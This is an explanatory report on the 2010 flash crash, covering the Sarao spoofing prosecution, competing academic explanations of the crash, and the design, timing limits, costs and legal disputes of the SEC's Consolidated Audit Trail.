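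The CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how prices moved in the five seconds after sell orders outnumbered buy orders. He also fitted a statistical model in which prices, trades and waiting orders affect one another. He found that an excess of sell orders tended to precede lower prices. He was more guarded about May 6. Lofchie's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes his conclusion that the program contributed to imbalances and conditions "that the regulators say led to the liquidity deterioration" before the crash.

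Lofchie objected that everyone with an order in the book contributes to one side of it, and that Hendershott was repeating the regulators' view of what followed instead of testing it. Both points seem right. He also doubted that trading with so little effect on some 800 other days could have been so important on one. That is less persuasive, because trading that has little effect in a stable market could have a large effect in a fragile one. The small size of the measured effects is a bigger problem. The Professor (2015), in *A Matter of Magnitudes*, a blog post written the day after the CFTC released the declaration, argued that Hendershott's own estimates were so small that they undermined the claim they were meant to support.

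### What the plea settled

No court tested any of this at trial. The indictment had 22 counts: one of wire fraud covering the whole scheme, one of spoofing, and, for each of ten days including May 6, 2010, one of commodities fraud and one of price manipulation. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), dated November 9, Sarao pleaded guilty to the wire fraud and spoofing counts.

The spoofing count concerned orders placed on March 10, 2014. It could not have covered the crash of May 6, 2010, because the ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011. The statute, as quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, requires only an "intent to cancel" the order before it trades, so an order can be illegal even if nobody reacts to it. Sarao admitted placing five sell orders of 300 contracts on the morning of March 10 with the intent to cancel them, and canceling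 them 86 minutes later. Wire fraud required a scheme to defraud and electronic messages sent to carry it out. Like spoofing, it did not require proof that the scheme had crashed a market.

Price manipulation does involve causation. In the civil case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recorded that Sarao was able to influence the price, intended to do so, and caused artificial prices, including several times on May 6. But a price only one tick too low is artificial, so this finding does not establish that he caused the crash.

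Sarao formally admitted a link to the crash. In his plea, he accepted the facts alleged in the wire fraud count, which included a section headed with the claim that he had contributed to the crash. In the civil settlement, he admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint. Reuters' *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) accordingly described him as pleading guilty to charges that he contributed to the crash. These admissions are good evidence of what he intended but poor evidence of how other firms' programs responded to his orders, which he had no way of knowing. The settlement also forbade him to deny the allegations in public, so his later silence is not evidence of a link either.

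Sarao had to give up $12.87 million, the unlawful profit stated in the plea, and pay a civil penalty of twice that amount. The settlement also banned him permanently from trading futures. Early reports, including Morris (2016), put the expected prison term at 78 to 97 months. In January 2020, Judge Virginia Kendall instead sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

### Do distant orders move the price?

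While the criminal case was still open, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) tested the government's claim using a record of every change to the E-mini's ten visible price levels, timed to the millisecond. These are the right levels for judging what a spoofer's orders might have done, because other traders could see them.

Their first results are consistent with the charges. After about 2:00, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by an unusual margin, but only at the fifth to tenth levels of the order book, roughly where Sarao kept his orders. The four levels closest to the market were fairly balanced. There were similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May, when Sarao was also layering, but none of those days ended in a crash.

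They then asked whether such imbalances predict prices. Taking 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, including May 6, they divided each day into five-second intervals and fitted the equation

*r*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*d*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where *r*ₜ is the percentage price change in one interval, *d*ₜ₋₁ is the number of sell orders minus buy orders in the previous interval, and εₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If an excess of sell orders pushes prices down, β₁ should be negative. At levels 4 to 7, an extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side, a typical amount for Sarao, went with a fall of 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of one percent, and the E-mini lost about 500 of them just before the halt. Across all ten levels, the effect was smaller still and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second model, similar to Hendershott's, followed prices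 for two minutes after a sudden block of 2,400 sell orders and found a total effect of at most about two hundredths of a basis point.

Comparing 0.0135 with 500 somewhat understates Sarao's effect, because his orders stayed in the book for 143 minutes and the equation predicts another tiny fall every five seconds. If none of those falls faded, they would add up to about 30 basis points for the orders he showed between 12:17 and 2:40. The consent order's average of one tick every seven minutes would give about 45 basis points. Either figure is around a tenth of the 361 basis points that the E-mini lost over that time. On these estimates, Sarao's orders may have made a slow decline slightly worse, but they don't come close to explaining the plunge that followed.

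The estimates come mostly from ordinary days. The result for levels 4 to 7 was statistically significant only when the sample included May 6. Aldrich and colleagues think this could easily be coincidence, since Sarao's program was running on a day when prices fell for other reasons. But the same pattern would appear if distant orders affected prices only when traders were frightened, and one crash is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The test also measures the effect on prices, whereas the government argued that the imbalance drove away buyers. Checking that claim would require measuring whether buy orders disappeared after Sarao's sell orders arrived.

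### A simulated crash

The same study included a simulation meant to show that the regulators' 2010 explanation could work without Sarao. One agent represents ordinary traders and buys, sells or adds orders at random. Two others represent high-frequency traders and do the same until the price has dropped at least two ticks in two steps. Then they sell to everyone bidding the highest price and post new orders one tick lower, which can trigger more selling of the same kind. They do the opposite when prices rise. Each run covers about 17 minutes of trading, and a move of 5% within about a minute counts as a crash. To represent the large sell program, the researchers raised from 50% to 54% the chance that the ordinary agent's trade or new order was on the sell side.

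| Chance that the ordinary agent acts at each step | Runs that crash, no large seller | Runs that crash, with large seller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, the large seller makes crashes more likely, but the shortage of ordinary traders matters far more. The sell order therefore has a smaller role than the regulators gave it. The simulation provides no evidence about Sarao either way, because none of its agents looks at orders away from the best prices. Adding a spoofer's orders there could not change the result. The researchers say that other models could produce similar crashes.

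### Stale prices in a data feed

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause in the millisecond data. US exchanges send their share trades to a common feed, the consolidated tape. Off-exchange trades, which made up about 18% of trading in the index fund SPY on May 6, reach the same feed through separate reporting facilities. At 2:42:45, some reports of these trades began to arrive late. Because the market was falling fast, the late reports showed outdated prices, and the feed alternated between old and new prices.

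The rules required firms to mark a trade as late only after 90 seconds. The delay grew steadily and reached 90 seconds at 2:46:18. Until then, the late trades carried no label, and a program reading the feed could have mistaken them for current ones. The researchers measured the flickering by counting quarter-second intervals in which SPY's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. May 6 had 878, all after the delays began, and no other day in their sample had more than one.

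A program that could not determine the real price might sensibly stop trading, and firms had told the SEC that they withdrew partly because they doubted their data. But the delays started at least 45 seconds after the steep fall began, so they could have deepened it but not started it. They may have been only a symptom, if firms were trading faster than they could report their trades. Aldrich and colleagues leave this open because the answer depends on which feeds the trading programs used.

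The finding also complicates the explanation that the five-second halt ended the crash. In the millisecond data, prices kept slipping for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and started to rise when the late reports paused for about five seconds. The halt may have helped only by giving the reporting firms time to catch up. The labels cannot have started the recovery, because they appeared about half a minute after it began.

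The halt also did not restore normal links between markets. Before the halt, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange had responded to E-mini price changes within about eight milliseconds. The response then disappeared until roughly 2:55, either because messages were not getting through or because traders had stopped acting on them.

### Two separate defences

The study first argues that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause, because distant orders barely affect prices and because the nervous market and the large sell program were enough to explain the crash without him. The second reason takes the state of the market at 2:32 as given, but the government claimed that Sarao had helped to create that state. If his orders had driven buyers away, the market would have been healthier without him when the sell program started. So the case for leaving him out rests mainly on the price tests.

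Aldrich and colleagues concede that those tests cannot rule out Sarao's involvement. Some firms' programs may have watched for imbalances deep in the order book, and other traders may have left the market partly because of those imbalances. The researchers accept that this mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post", since nobody outside the firms has the programs. They add that any of the millions of actions in the market that day might have triggered the crash. This possibility is hard to refute, but it applies to almost everyone who traded.

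Their second argument is that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would lead to a crash. This would hold even if he was a but-for cause. The government accused him of spoofing on many days, and nothing like the crash happened on the others. Most of those days came after May 6, 2010, so they are better evidence of how unusual the crash was than of what he could have known beforehand. But he had already been layering that spring and had seen only small dips. Foreseeability also mattered for his sentence, because US sentencing guidelines count only reasonably foreseeable financial harm as a fraud's "actual loss".

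This argument seems stronger than the first, though it depends on how one describes the harm. Sarao intended prices to fall, so if the harm is a false price that costs other traders money, he foresaw it. Courts in compensation cases often hold a wrongdoer liable for harm of a foreseeable kind even when it is much larger than expected. But if the harm is the sudden collapse of the US stock market, it is hard to see how he could have predicted it from a screen showing ten price levels.

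## What academic studies of the crash found, and why they differ

The Sarao case was about what one trader's orders did, but most economists who have studied May 6 wanted to know how the market as a whole failed. They have variously concluded that high-frequency traders amplified the fall, that trading between markets broke down, that the fund manager sold too fast, and that buying and selling had been out of balance for hours. Only some of these answers conflict. Nobody could rerun the afternoon, so each group of researchers compared it with something else, and its answer depends heavily on the comparison it chose.

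### High-frequency traders and market makers

Kirilenko and colleagues had the most detailed data on who traded, covering every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6 and the accounts on both sides. They called an account an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it bought and sold regularly but never held a large position relative to its trading volume. They classified the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers. Because they defined both groups using only the earlier days, they could check whether either behaved differently on May 6.

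They defined other groups by what the accounts did on May 6. A "fundamental seller" was an account that traded at least ten contracts and ended the day with net sales of at least 15% of its volume. Fundamental sellers therefore sold a lot that day partly by definition, but the definition did not require them to sell so much of it within a few minutes.

The main test compares the change in each group's holdings each second with the price change in that second and in the 20 seconds before. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that outside the crash, high-frequency traders bought about 31 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick than when it stayed still. Market makers traded in the opposite direction from the price, buying about 15 contracts when it fell by a tick.

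Between 2:32 and the trading halt, the market makers' pattern changed. They bought only about one contract for each tick that the price fell in the same second, and they tended to sell in the next second. The high-frequency traders' pattern showed no clear change, but the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, which is too little data to show that it stayed the same. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 14 contracts either way on the change in their same-second response, nearly half their usual response of 31.

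Kirilenko and colleagues changed their description of high-frequency traders considerably between versions of their paper. In 2011 they wrote that these traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". In 2014 they wrote that the traders had "contributed to" the crash. In the published 2017 version, they state only that the trading pattern of this group "did not change when prices fell".

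The 2011 version already reported that high-frequency traders had not changed their behavior, so this is not the retreat it appears to be. Both claims can be true, because behavior that does little harm on a calm day can do a lot when prices are falling. The 2014 version explains how. Suppose that only 100 contracts of buy orders are left at the best price, 1000.00. High-frequency traders notice first, sell to those buyers, and post their own buy orders one tick lower, at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the 100 contracts back and make $1,250. On most days this only makes a small price move happen a few milliseconds sooner. When prices are already falling, it can happen at every step down, and slower market makers keep buying just before the price drops. These market makers protect themselves by holding less, which leaves them less able to absorb the next large sale.

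Some of the evidence fits this explanation. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all aggressive sales, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price dropped a tick. They also made more money than usual on May 6, while market makers lost money during the crash. But the researchers could not measure how much the habit costs market makers, because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results came out. The claim that high-frequency trading had already made the market more fragile is therefore still a hypothesis.

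On May 6, the high-frequency traders' share of the last 100 contracts before a price drop fell from 55% to 39%. In 2014 the researchers listed this among "significant changes" in the traders' patterns, but in 2017 they called the traders' behavior that day "qualitatively similar". Both descriptions are defensible, because the share fell by almost a third but these traders were still much more active just before a price drop than at other times.

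The findings on market makers changed more than the wording on high-frequency traders did. In 2011 the researchers looked at the minutes of the fall and concluded that market makers had not significantly altered their strategies. By 2017 they had directly compared market makers' behavior during the fall with ordinary trading and found a clear difference. They had also become more careful about causes. They wrote that they drew no causal inferences from these regressions because prices and holdings are "jointly determined", which means the regressions cannot separate the effect of each on the other.

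Neither group could have absorbed the large sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, and the fund manager was selling 75,000. The 2011 version concludes that high-frequency traders could have neither caused nor prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies. That conclusion treats their usual strategies as the norm. Someone who thinks firms earning steady profits as middlemen should hold more in an emergency would reach a different conclusion from the same numbers.

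### The price link between markets

Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on the E-mini. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, compared prices across markets and also had data on the large seller's own trades. They argue that arbitrage between the markets broke down. Without arbitrageurs to connect them to buyers in other markets, E-mini sellers can sell only to whoever is buying E-minis at that moment.

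Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same stocks stopped matching across venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were also the first to crash. He suggests that a measure of these price gaps might give investors a few minutes' warning. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for the mechanism "suggestive", which seems right. A breakdown in arbitrage could have caused the crash, but both could also have happened because firms stopped trusting their data and pulled back.

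It is also uncertain when the link between futures and funds failed, because the answer depends on how one measures it. In the millisecond data that Aldrich and colleagues used, SPY orders stopped following the E-mini only after the halt. This doesn't refute Menkveld and Yueshen, since two prices can move together while a gap between them persists.

The evidence is stronger for the recovery. The E-mini rose more slowly than SPY, and at one point sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Arbitrageurs normally close such a gap almost at once. The fund manager was doing most of its selling in those minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that poor prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale. Selling the whole $4.1 billion at a 1% discount would have cost only $41 million, so most of that estimate probably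 reflects the crash itself. Yueshen calls the seller a victim of the crash. That may well be right, but the seller's losses don't rule out the possibility that it started the fall.

The same trade data helped to settle a dispute about how the program sold. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the sell orders were market orders, as Kirilenko and colleagues report. Market orders are by definition marketable, which means they trade immediately against somebody else's waiting order. This contradicts Nanex's argument that the seller never submitted marketable orders. If Nanex were right, the program would only have posted offers and waited for buyers, and could not have directly used up the buy orders in the book, as the regulators' account suggests it did.

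Nanex was therefore wrong about "never", but may have been right about much of the selling. The other half were limit orders, some of which may have waited for buyers. Fundamental sellers as a group were more patient than usual that day. About 40% of their orders could trade immediately, compared with 47% over the previous three days, according to the 2011 version of the Kirilenko paper.

Nanex's data also led to another theory, summarised in *2010 flash crash*, doc.surf's copy of the Wikipedia article. High-frequency traders were sending exchanges batches of orders priced too far from the market to trade, and these may have overloaded the exchanges on May 6. Aldrich and colleagues found late trade reports, which show that some systems did fall behind. But testing the theory would require records of how the exchanges' computers were performing and what was slowing them down.

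In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), Ananth Madhavan found that the funds whose prices reached stub-quote levels were traded across relatively many venues. This helps explain why some securities were hit harder than others, but not where the crash began, since the E-mini trades on a single exchange and fell anyway.

### How far the sale should have moved the price

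*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates how much a sale of this size should move prices. The conventional assumption is that selling 1% of the market's total value lowers prices by 1%, which implies that the May 6 sale should have lowered them by only 0.03%. This is the strongest argument that the order was too small to matter.

Kyle and Obizhaeva think the conventional estimate extrapolates wrongly from single shares to the whole market. In their theory, trading runs on "business time", measured in market events instead of seconds. Business time passes about 225 times faster in the stock market as a whole than in a less liquid individual share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. On the same scale, the May 6 sale, which was 1.49% of average daily volume, was like selling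 more than three days' volume of a single share.

"Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes" measured how prices respond to orders in individual US shares, using about 400,000 orders that institutions placed from 2001 to 2005 when moving portfolios. It scaled the results up and applied them to five crashes with published figures for the amount sold. In 1929, the sellers were investors who had borrowed to buy shares. In the crash of October 1987, they were portfolio insurers, who sold automatically as prices fell. The other sellers were George Soros three days later, the bank Société Générale, which was getting rid of a rogue trader's positions in 2008, and a fund manager in 2010.

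| Event | Sale as share of average daily volume | Actual fall | Kyle and Obizhaeva's prediction | Conventional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 crash | 265% | 25% | 46% | 1.4% |
| 1987 crash | 67% | 32% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Soros, 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale, 2008 | 28% | 9.4% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 1.5% | 5.12% | 0.61% | 0.03% |

Their prediction for the flash crash is about twenty times the conventional one, but the actual fall was still more than eight times as large as they predicted, the worst fit of the five crashes. They describe the falls in the flash crashes as "somewhat larger" than predicted, which understates the gap.

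Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that speed explains the difference. Their formula doesn't account for how quickly a sale takes place or how fragile the market is, and the two sales that took only minutes, in 1987 and 2010, both moved prices much further than predicted. In a 2019 version of their paper, they calculated that sales as large as these two should happen several times a year. They conjectured that most such sales don't cause crashes because the sellers carry them out more slowly.

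This weakly supports the regulators' emphasis on how the fund manager sold. The study uses speed to explain what the formula leaves out, but only two of the sales were fast. A thin order book or amplification by high-frequency traders could explain the difference just as well. All five cases are also crashes, and a fairer test would include large, fast sales that no crash followed. The study is not fully independent of the others, since Kyle co-wrote the Kirilenko paper and had worked on the E-mini for the CFTC.

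The calculation helps in judging whether the crash was foreseeable. In 2016, Kyle and Obizhaeva pointed out that these sellers knew how much they intended to sell and could have estimated the effect on prices. But if the fund manager had used this formula, it would have expected a fall of about 0.6%, roughly an ordinary day's movement. To foresee a crash, it would also have had to understand how the speed of its selling would affect that particular market.

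### Signs of trouble before the sale

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for problems earlier in the day, in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011). Order flow is "toxic", in their terms, when the firms that post quotes are losing money to better-informed traders without realising it. If it becomes toxic enough, those firms leave. To estimate toxicity, the researchers divided trading into buckets of equal volume and measured how one-sided each bucket was:

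VPIN = average of |*B* − *S*| / *V* over the most recent buckets

Here *B* is the volume initiated by buyers, *S* is the volume initiated by sellers, and *V* is the size of a bucket. A bucket of 40,000 contracts, with 26,000 initiated by buyers and 14,000 by sellers, has a value of 0.3. The measure was abnormally high for hours before the crash, which suggested that market makers had been under pressure well before the fund manager started to sell.

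Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this finding in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical connection with trading volume. This is a serious objection, because heavy trading was already obvious that afternoon without any special measure. Even if the original finding is right, it describes a market condition that can help explain why a large sale did so much damage. It does not show that the market would have crashed without such a sale.

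### Which disagreements are about facts

| Study | Data | Comparison | Taken as given | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade by account, May 3–6 | The three previous days | The large sale; each group's usual behavior | Market makers' trading changed; high-frequency traders' did not detectably change |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The seller's trades; prices in several markets | Prices elsewhere at the same moment | The sale as it was carried out | Arbitrage failed, so the seller reached too few buyers |
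| Kyle and Obizhaeva | Size of the sale; earlier volume and volatility | Ordinary share orders; four other crashes | Normal speed and normal conditions | The sale's size accounts for 0.61% of a 5.12% fall |
| Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara | E-mini prices and volumes | Earlier values of the same measure | The method of sorting trades into buying and selling | Trading was abnormally one-sided for hours |
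| Madhavan | Trading in funds across venues | Funds that suffered less | The fall in the wider market | Funds with more scattered trading did worse |

Records can settle some of these disputes. People with access to the seller's trades could check whether it used market orders. Anyone with the E-mini data can check when VPIN peaked, provided researchers agree on how to calculate it. It should also be possible to establish when arbitrage failed, once they agree on what counts as failure.

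Other disagreements arise because the researchers asked different questions. None of these studies tests whether the market would have crashed without the large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues accept the regulators' conclusion that the sale started the fall, and then ask who behaved abnormally during it. They find that market makers did so more clearly than high-frequency traders, but this is little evidence of who did the most damage. Madhavan's finding about funds is compatible with almost any view of how the fall began.

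Studies disagree about why the fall was so deep. If Kyle and Obizhaeva are right about the size of the sale, about 4.5 percentage points of the fall need another explanation. The speed of the sale, the habits of high-frequency traders, the withdrawal of market makers and the failure of arbitrage could each have contributed, but nobody has estimated by how much. There may be no single way to divide the fall among them. Suppose that fast selling and broken arbitrage each do little harm without the other. Removing either one would then have prevented most of the damage, so nearly all of it could be attributed to either.

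### Why nobody could run the day again

The best way to choose between these explanations would be counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded episode with one action changed or removed. For example, slowing the sale to five hours would show whether prices still collapsed. Aldrich and colleagues, quoted in WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, explain that researchers can't do this because they don't have the trading programs and can't reproduce the human traders' strategies.

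Better trading records alone would not solve this. If an investigator deletes the fund manager's 35,000 sales before the halt from the E-mini data, the buyers of those contracts have no seller, and everyone else's orders still react to a fall in prices that might not have happened. To repair the record, the investigator has to decide what thousands of traders would have done instead, so the result depends on the investigator's model of them. The simulation by Aldrich and colleagues has this problem because they had to invent its traders.

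The records were also incomplete. Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on trades, so they could not see cancelled orders. In 2011 they could not explain why long-term buyers had taken so long to step in. Some of these buyers may have mistaken a shortage of liquidity for bad economic news. "Opportunistic" traders, a separate group that probably included arbitrageurs, may already have bought heavily earlier in the day and been unable to hedge further purchases quickly in other markets. The researchers wrote that finding out would require data from all venues, products and traders. They also warned in 2014 that other researchers were unlikely ever to check their results, because the data were confidential.

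A partial replay might have been possible if investigators had collected the programs soon after the crash. They could have removed a particular order from the market data one firm's program received that afternoon, then run the program on the altered data. They would also have needed the program's settings, the firm's holdings and risk limits, and the exact times at which the data arrived. The replay would have shown the first decision that changed. But once the program traded differently than it had that day, other programs would have reacted, and the rest of the recorded data would no longer have applied. To go further, investigators would have needed to run all the important programs together and represent the people deciding whether to switch them off.

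## The audit trail built after the crash

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database that would record every order in US shares and listed options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell shares at a set price). The SEC wanted the basic ability to follow an order from one firm to the next. The resulting Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does not contain anyone's trading programs, so investigators cannot use it to replay a crash.

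### Why the old records took months to assemble

In 2010, regulators found out who was behind a trade through "electronic blue sheets", a system from the late 1980s in which brokers answered requests for data. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the blue sheets covered only completed trades and gave dates but not times. A broker that bought shares for a client in fifty pieces might report a single average price, and the same client could appear under different names at different brokers. Rebuilding one day's trading in one company's shares could take hundreds of requests, and a broker might need weeks to answer fully.

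The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also kept audit trails of orders, but each covered only part of the market. FINRA's trail left out activity on the exchanges and the orders that registered market makers placed for themselves, which were among the most important orders on May 6. By 2012 FINRA was running more than 40 billion checks a day on this data and rejecting almost 425,000 reports. If one firm reported sending an order and the next firm had no record of receiving it, neither firm corrected the mismatch.

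The SEC's staff could not accurately rebuild the share market's order books from these trails, which is a large part of why the share data took them three months.

### What Rule 613 required

Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in July 2012, ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run the new system together. The SEC had originally proposed requiring real-time reports, one format for everyone and a single identifier that stayed with each order from start to finish. It estimated that creating such a system would cost about $4 billion, assuming it had to be built from scratch. After the industry objected, the SEC accepted reports by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and let firms keep their own order numbers, provided the database could link them. Regulators can therefore use the CAT to investigate a crash afterwards, but not to stop one.

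The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) requires firms to report each quote and order when they create it and whenever they route, modify, cancel or execute it. Cancellations matter because a spoofer's orders hardly ever trade, so the blue sheets would not have shown them. Every broker, exchange and account holder has a code, as does anyone else who can trade on the account. Each report needs a time stamp to the millisecond or finer.

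### Following one order

Suppose a pension fund asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. A records the order under its own number, A1, with a code for the customer, and sends it to broker B with the routing number R7. B reports receiving the order with routing number R7, gives the order its own number, B3, and splits it between two exchanges. One exchange reports filling an order for 600 shares, and the other reports that B cancelled an order for 400.

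A FINRA subsidiary now operates the database and joins these reports in what the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". A1 leads to R7, R7 to B3, and B3 to the two exchange orders. The system then attaches the same new identifier to every event in the chain, so an investigator can retrieve the whole history at once.

The chain breaks if B reports the wrong routing number. Firms receive notice of errors found in the first checks by noon on the day after the trade, and they have until 8 a.m. on the third day to send corrections. Regulators can see raw data on the second day and corrected, linked data on the sixth. A trade group for high-frequency firms has urged the SEC to stop requiring both the sender and the exchange to report the same order. This would save money, but the duplicate report exposes mistakes in the first.

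The customer codes let investigators distinguish between customers who trade through the same broker. Without them, several innocent customers' orders can together look like manipulation, and one manipulator's orders can be hidden among everyone else's. To create each code, the broker scrambles the customer's tax number and the system scrambles the result again, so the database never holds the number. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may have several government identity numbers and therefore several codes.

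The CAT does not cover futures, which is its largest gap for investigating a crash like that of May 6. The fund manager's sell program and Sarao's layered orders were both in E-mini futures, so neither would appear in it. Investigators would still have to combine CAT data with a futures exchange's records.

### Clocks that disagree

Linking the records of an order is enough to put its events in sequence, because a firm cannot pass on an order before receiving it. But an investigator has to compare time stamps from different clocks to tell whether one firm withdrew its buy orders before or after another firm's sale.

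The exchanges must keep their clocks within 0.1 milliseconds of the time maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2016 the SEC approved reducing the brokers' tolerance from one second to 50 milliseconds, according to Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock-Sync Mandate* (2016). A notice in the Federal Register (2017) gives February 2018 as the deadline for firms that did not yet record milliseconds. Clocks used only for manual orders may still be off by up to a second. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* found that many people involved in the project thought these limits were too loose.

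Suppose broker A stamps a sale at exactly 10:00:00.000, and broker B stamps the cancellation of a buy order at 10:00:00.030. Each clock may be up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow, so the recorded gap of 30 milliseconds could be wrong by up to 100 milliseconds in either direction. The cancellation may have come anywhere from 70 milliseconds before the sale to 130 milliseconds after it, so investigators cannot tell from the timestamps whether it could have been a reaction to the sale.

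If every error within the tolerance is equally likely, and the two clocks err independently, the recorded order has about a 75% chance of being right. That may be good enough to guide an investigation, but it is weak evidence against a particular firm. Looking at more events from the same two brokers may not help, because a clock that is always 40 milliseconds fast skews every comparison in the same direction.

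To be certain of the order, the gap between the two stamps must be larger than the two tolerances added together.

| Clocks compared | Tolerance of each | Gap needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|
| Two US brokers, manual orders | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Two US brokers, electronic orders | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| A US broker and a US exchange | 50 ms and 0.1 ms | 50.1 ms |
| Two US exchanges | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
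| Two EU firms, most electronic trading | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| Two EU high-frequency firms | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |

The European figures come from rules that took effect in January 2018 with MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets. These rules hold high-frequency firms to a standard 500 times stricter than the American one for brokers. According to Timebeat's *FINRA CAT/NMS Reporting Obligations Made Easy*, American high-frequency firms are generally expected to meet the 100-microsecond standard in practice. However, investigators can rely less on an expectation than on a rule, and Timebeat has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells clock synchronisation.

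The American limits hinder investigators less than the example suggests, because much of what matters happens at the exchanges, whose clocks are good. Investigators can usually tell which order reached the market first. They are uncertain about what happened inside and between brokers, such as when a customer's instruction arrived and when the broker acted on it. Programs were already reacting to each other within about eight milliseconds in 2010, so a clock that is off by 50 milliseconds can easily make a reaction look like a cause.

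Investigators can also use the exchanges' clocks to help correct the brokers' clocks. If a broker records sending an order at 10:00:00.040, and the exchange records receiving it at 10:00:00.010, the broker's clock must have been at least about 30 milliseconds fast. The rule allows an error of at most 50 milliseconds, so if the broker was complying, its clock was between about 30 and 50 milliseconds fast. An investigator can then date the broker's other events around that time to within a range of about 20 milliseconds instead of 100. This works only when both ends report the order, which is another reason to keep the duplicate reports.

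### Fourteen years and ten times the data

The exchanges and FINRA submitted a plan for the audit trail in September 2014 and replaced it five months later. The SEC approved the new version in November 2016. In January 2017 the exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies to build and run the database, and two years later they replaced Thesys with FINRA. The SEC phased in reporting by brokers from 2020, and the exchanges and FINRA declared the system fully implemented in July 2024, more than fourteen years after the crash.

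In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. None of these figures includes what brokers spend preparing their reports.

Much of the overrun came from the volume of data. The plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. Records cost less than the SEC had expected, at about $1.60 per million under the first 2025 budget, compared with the $3.80 implied by the original estimates. Automated quoting explains much of the extra volume. The options market's public feed carried about 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and about 244 billion by March 2025.

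Some of the savings have come from keeping less data. Since March 2026 the operators have been allowed to delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other data after three years. Three years is short for this kind of investigation. The FBI agent swore the complaint against Sarao almost five years after the crash, so under the same limit the records of his orders that day could already have been deleted. Exchanges and brokers keep their own records, but investigators who had to rely on those would again have to assemble a case firm by firm.

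### Who may see it and who pays

The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the database. The SEC dropped the social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, then the names and addresses of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it ended all collection of customer details and allowed the operators to delete those already collected. Regulators can still follow one customer's trading across brokers using the code, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is, usually through the blue sheets that the CAT was supposed to improve on.

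This seems a reasonable compromise for reconstruction, because an investigator can establish that one trader placed a set of orders without knowing the trader's name. The name becomes necessary when someone has to be held responsible for the orders. But the codes are also in dispute. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, reported that a leak of SEC case files had strengthened demands to remove small investors' identifiers. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that it needs the codes to police its own market. Without them, it would again be hard to link customers across brokers.

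Opponents have also gone to court. One lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to order such a system at all. Another challenged how the SEC had split the costs between exchanges and brokers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down that split as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its decision on hold so the SEC could carry out an economic analysis.

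In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement funding plan. The exchanges and FINRA together pay one third, buyers' brokers pay another, and sellers' brokers pay the rest. The plan bars the operators from billing brokers after March 2028, and opponents challenged it in the same court within days. FINRA separately objects that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes on the committee that runs the system, so they can impose costs on everyone else.

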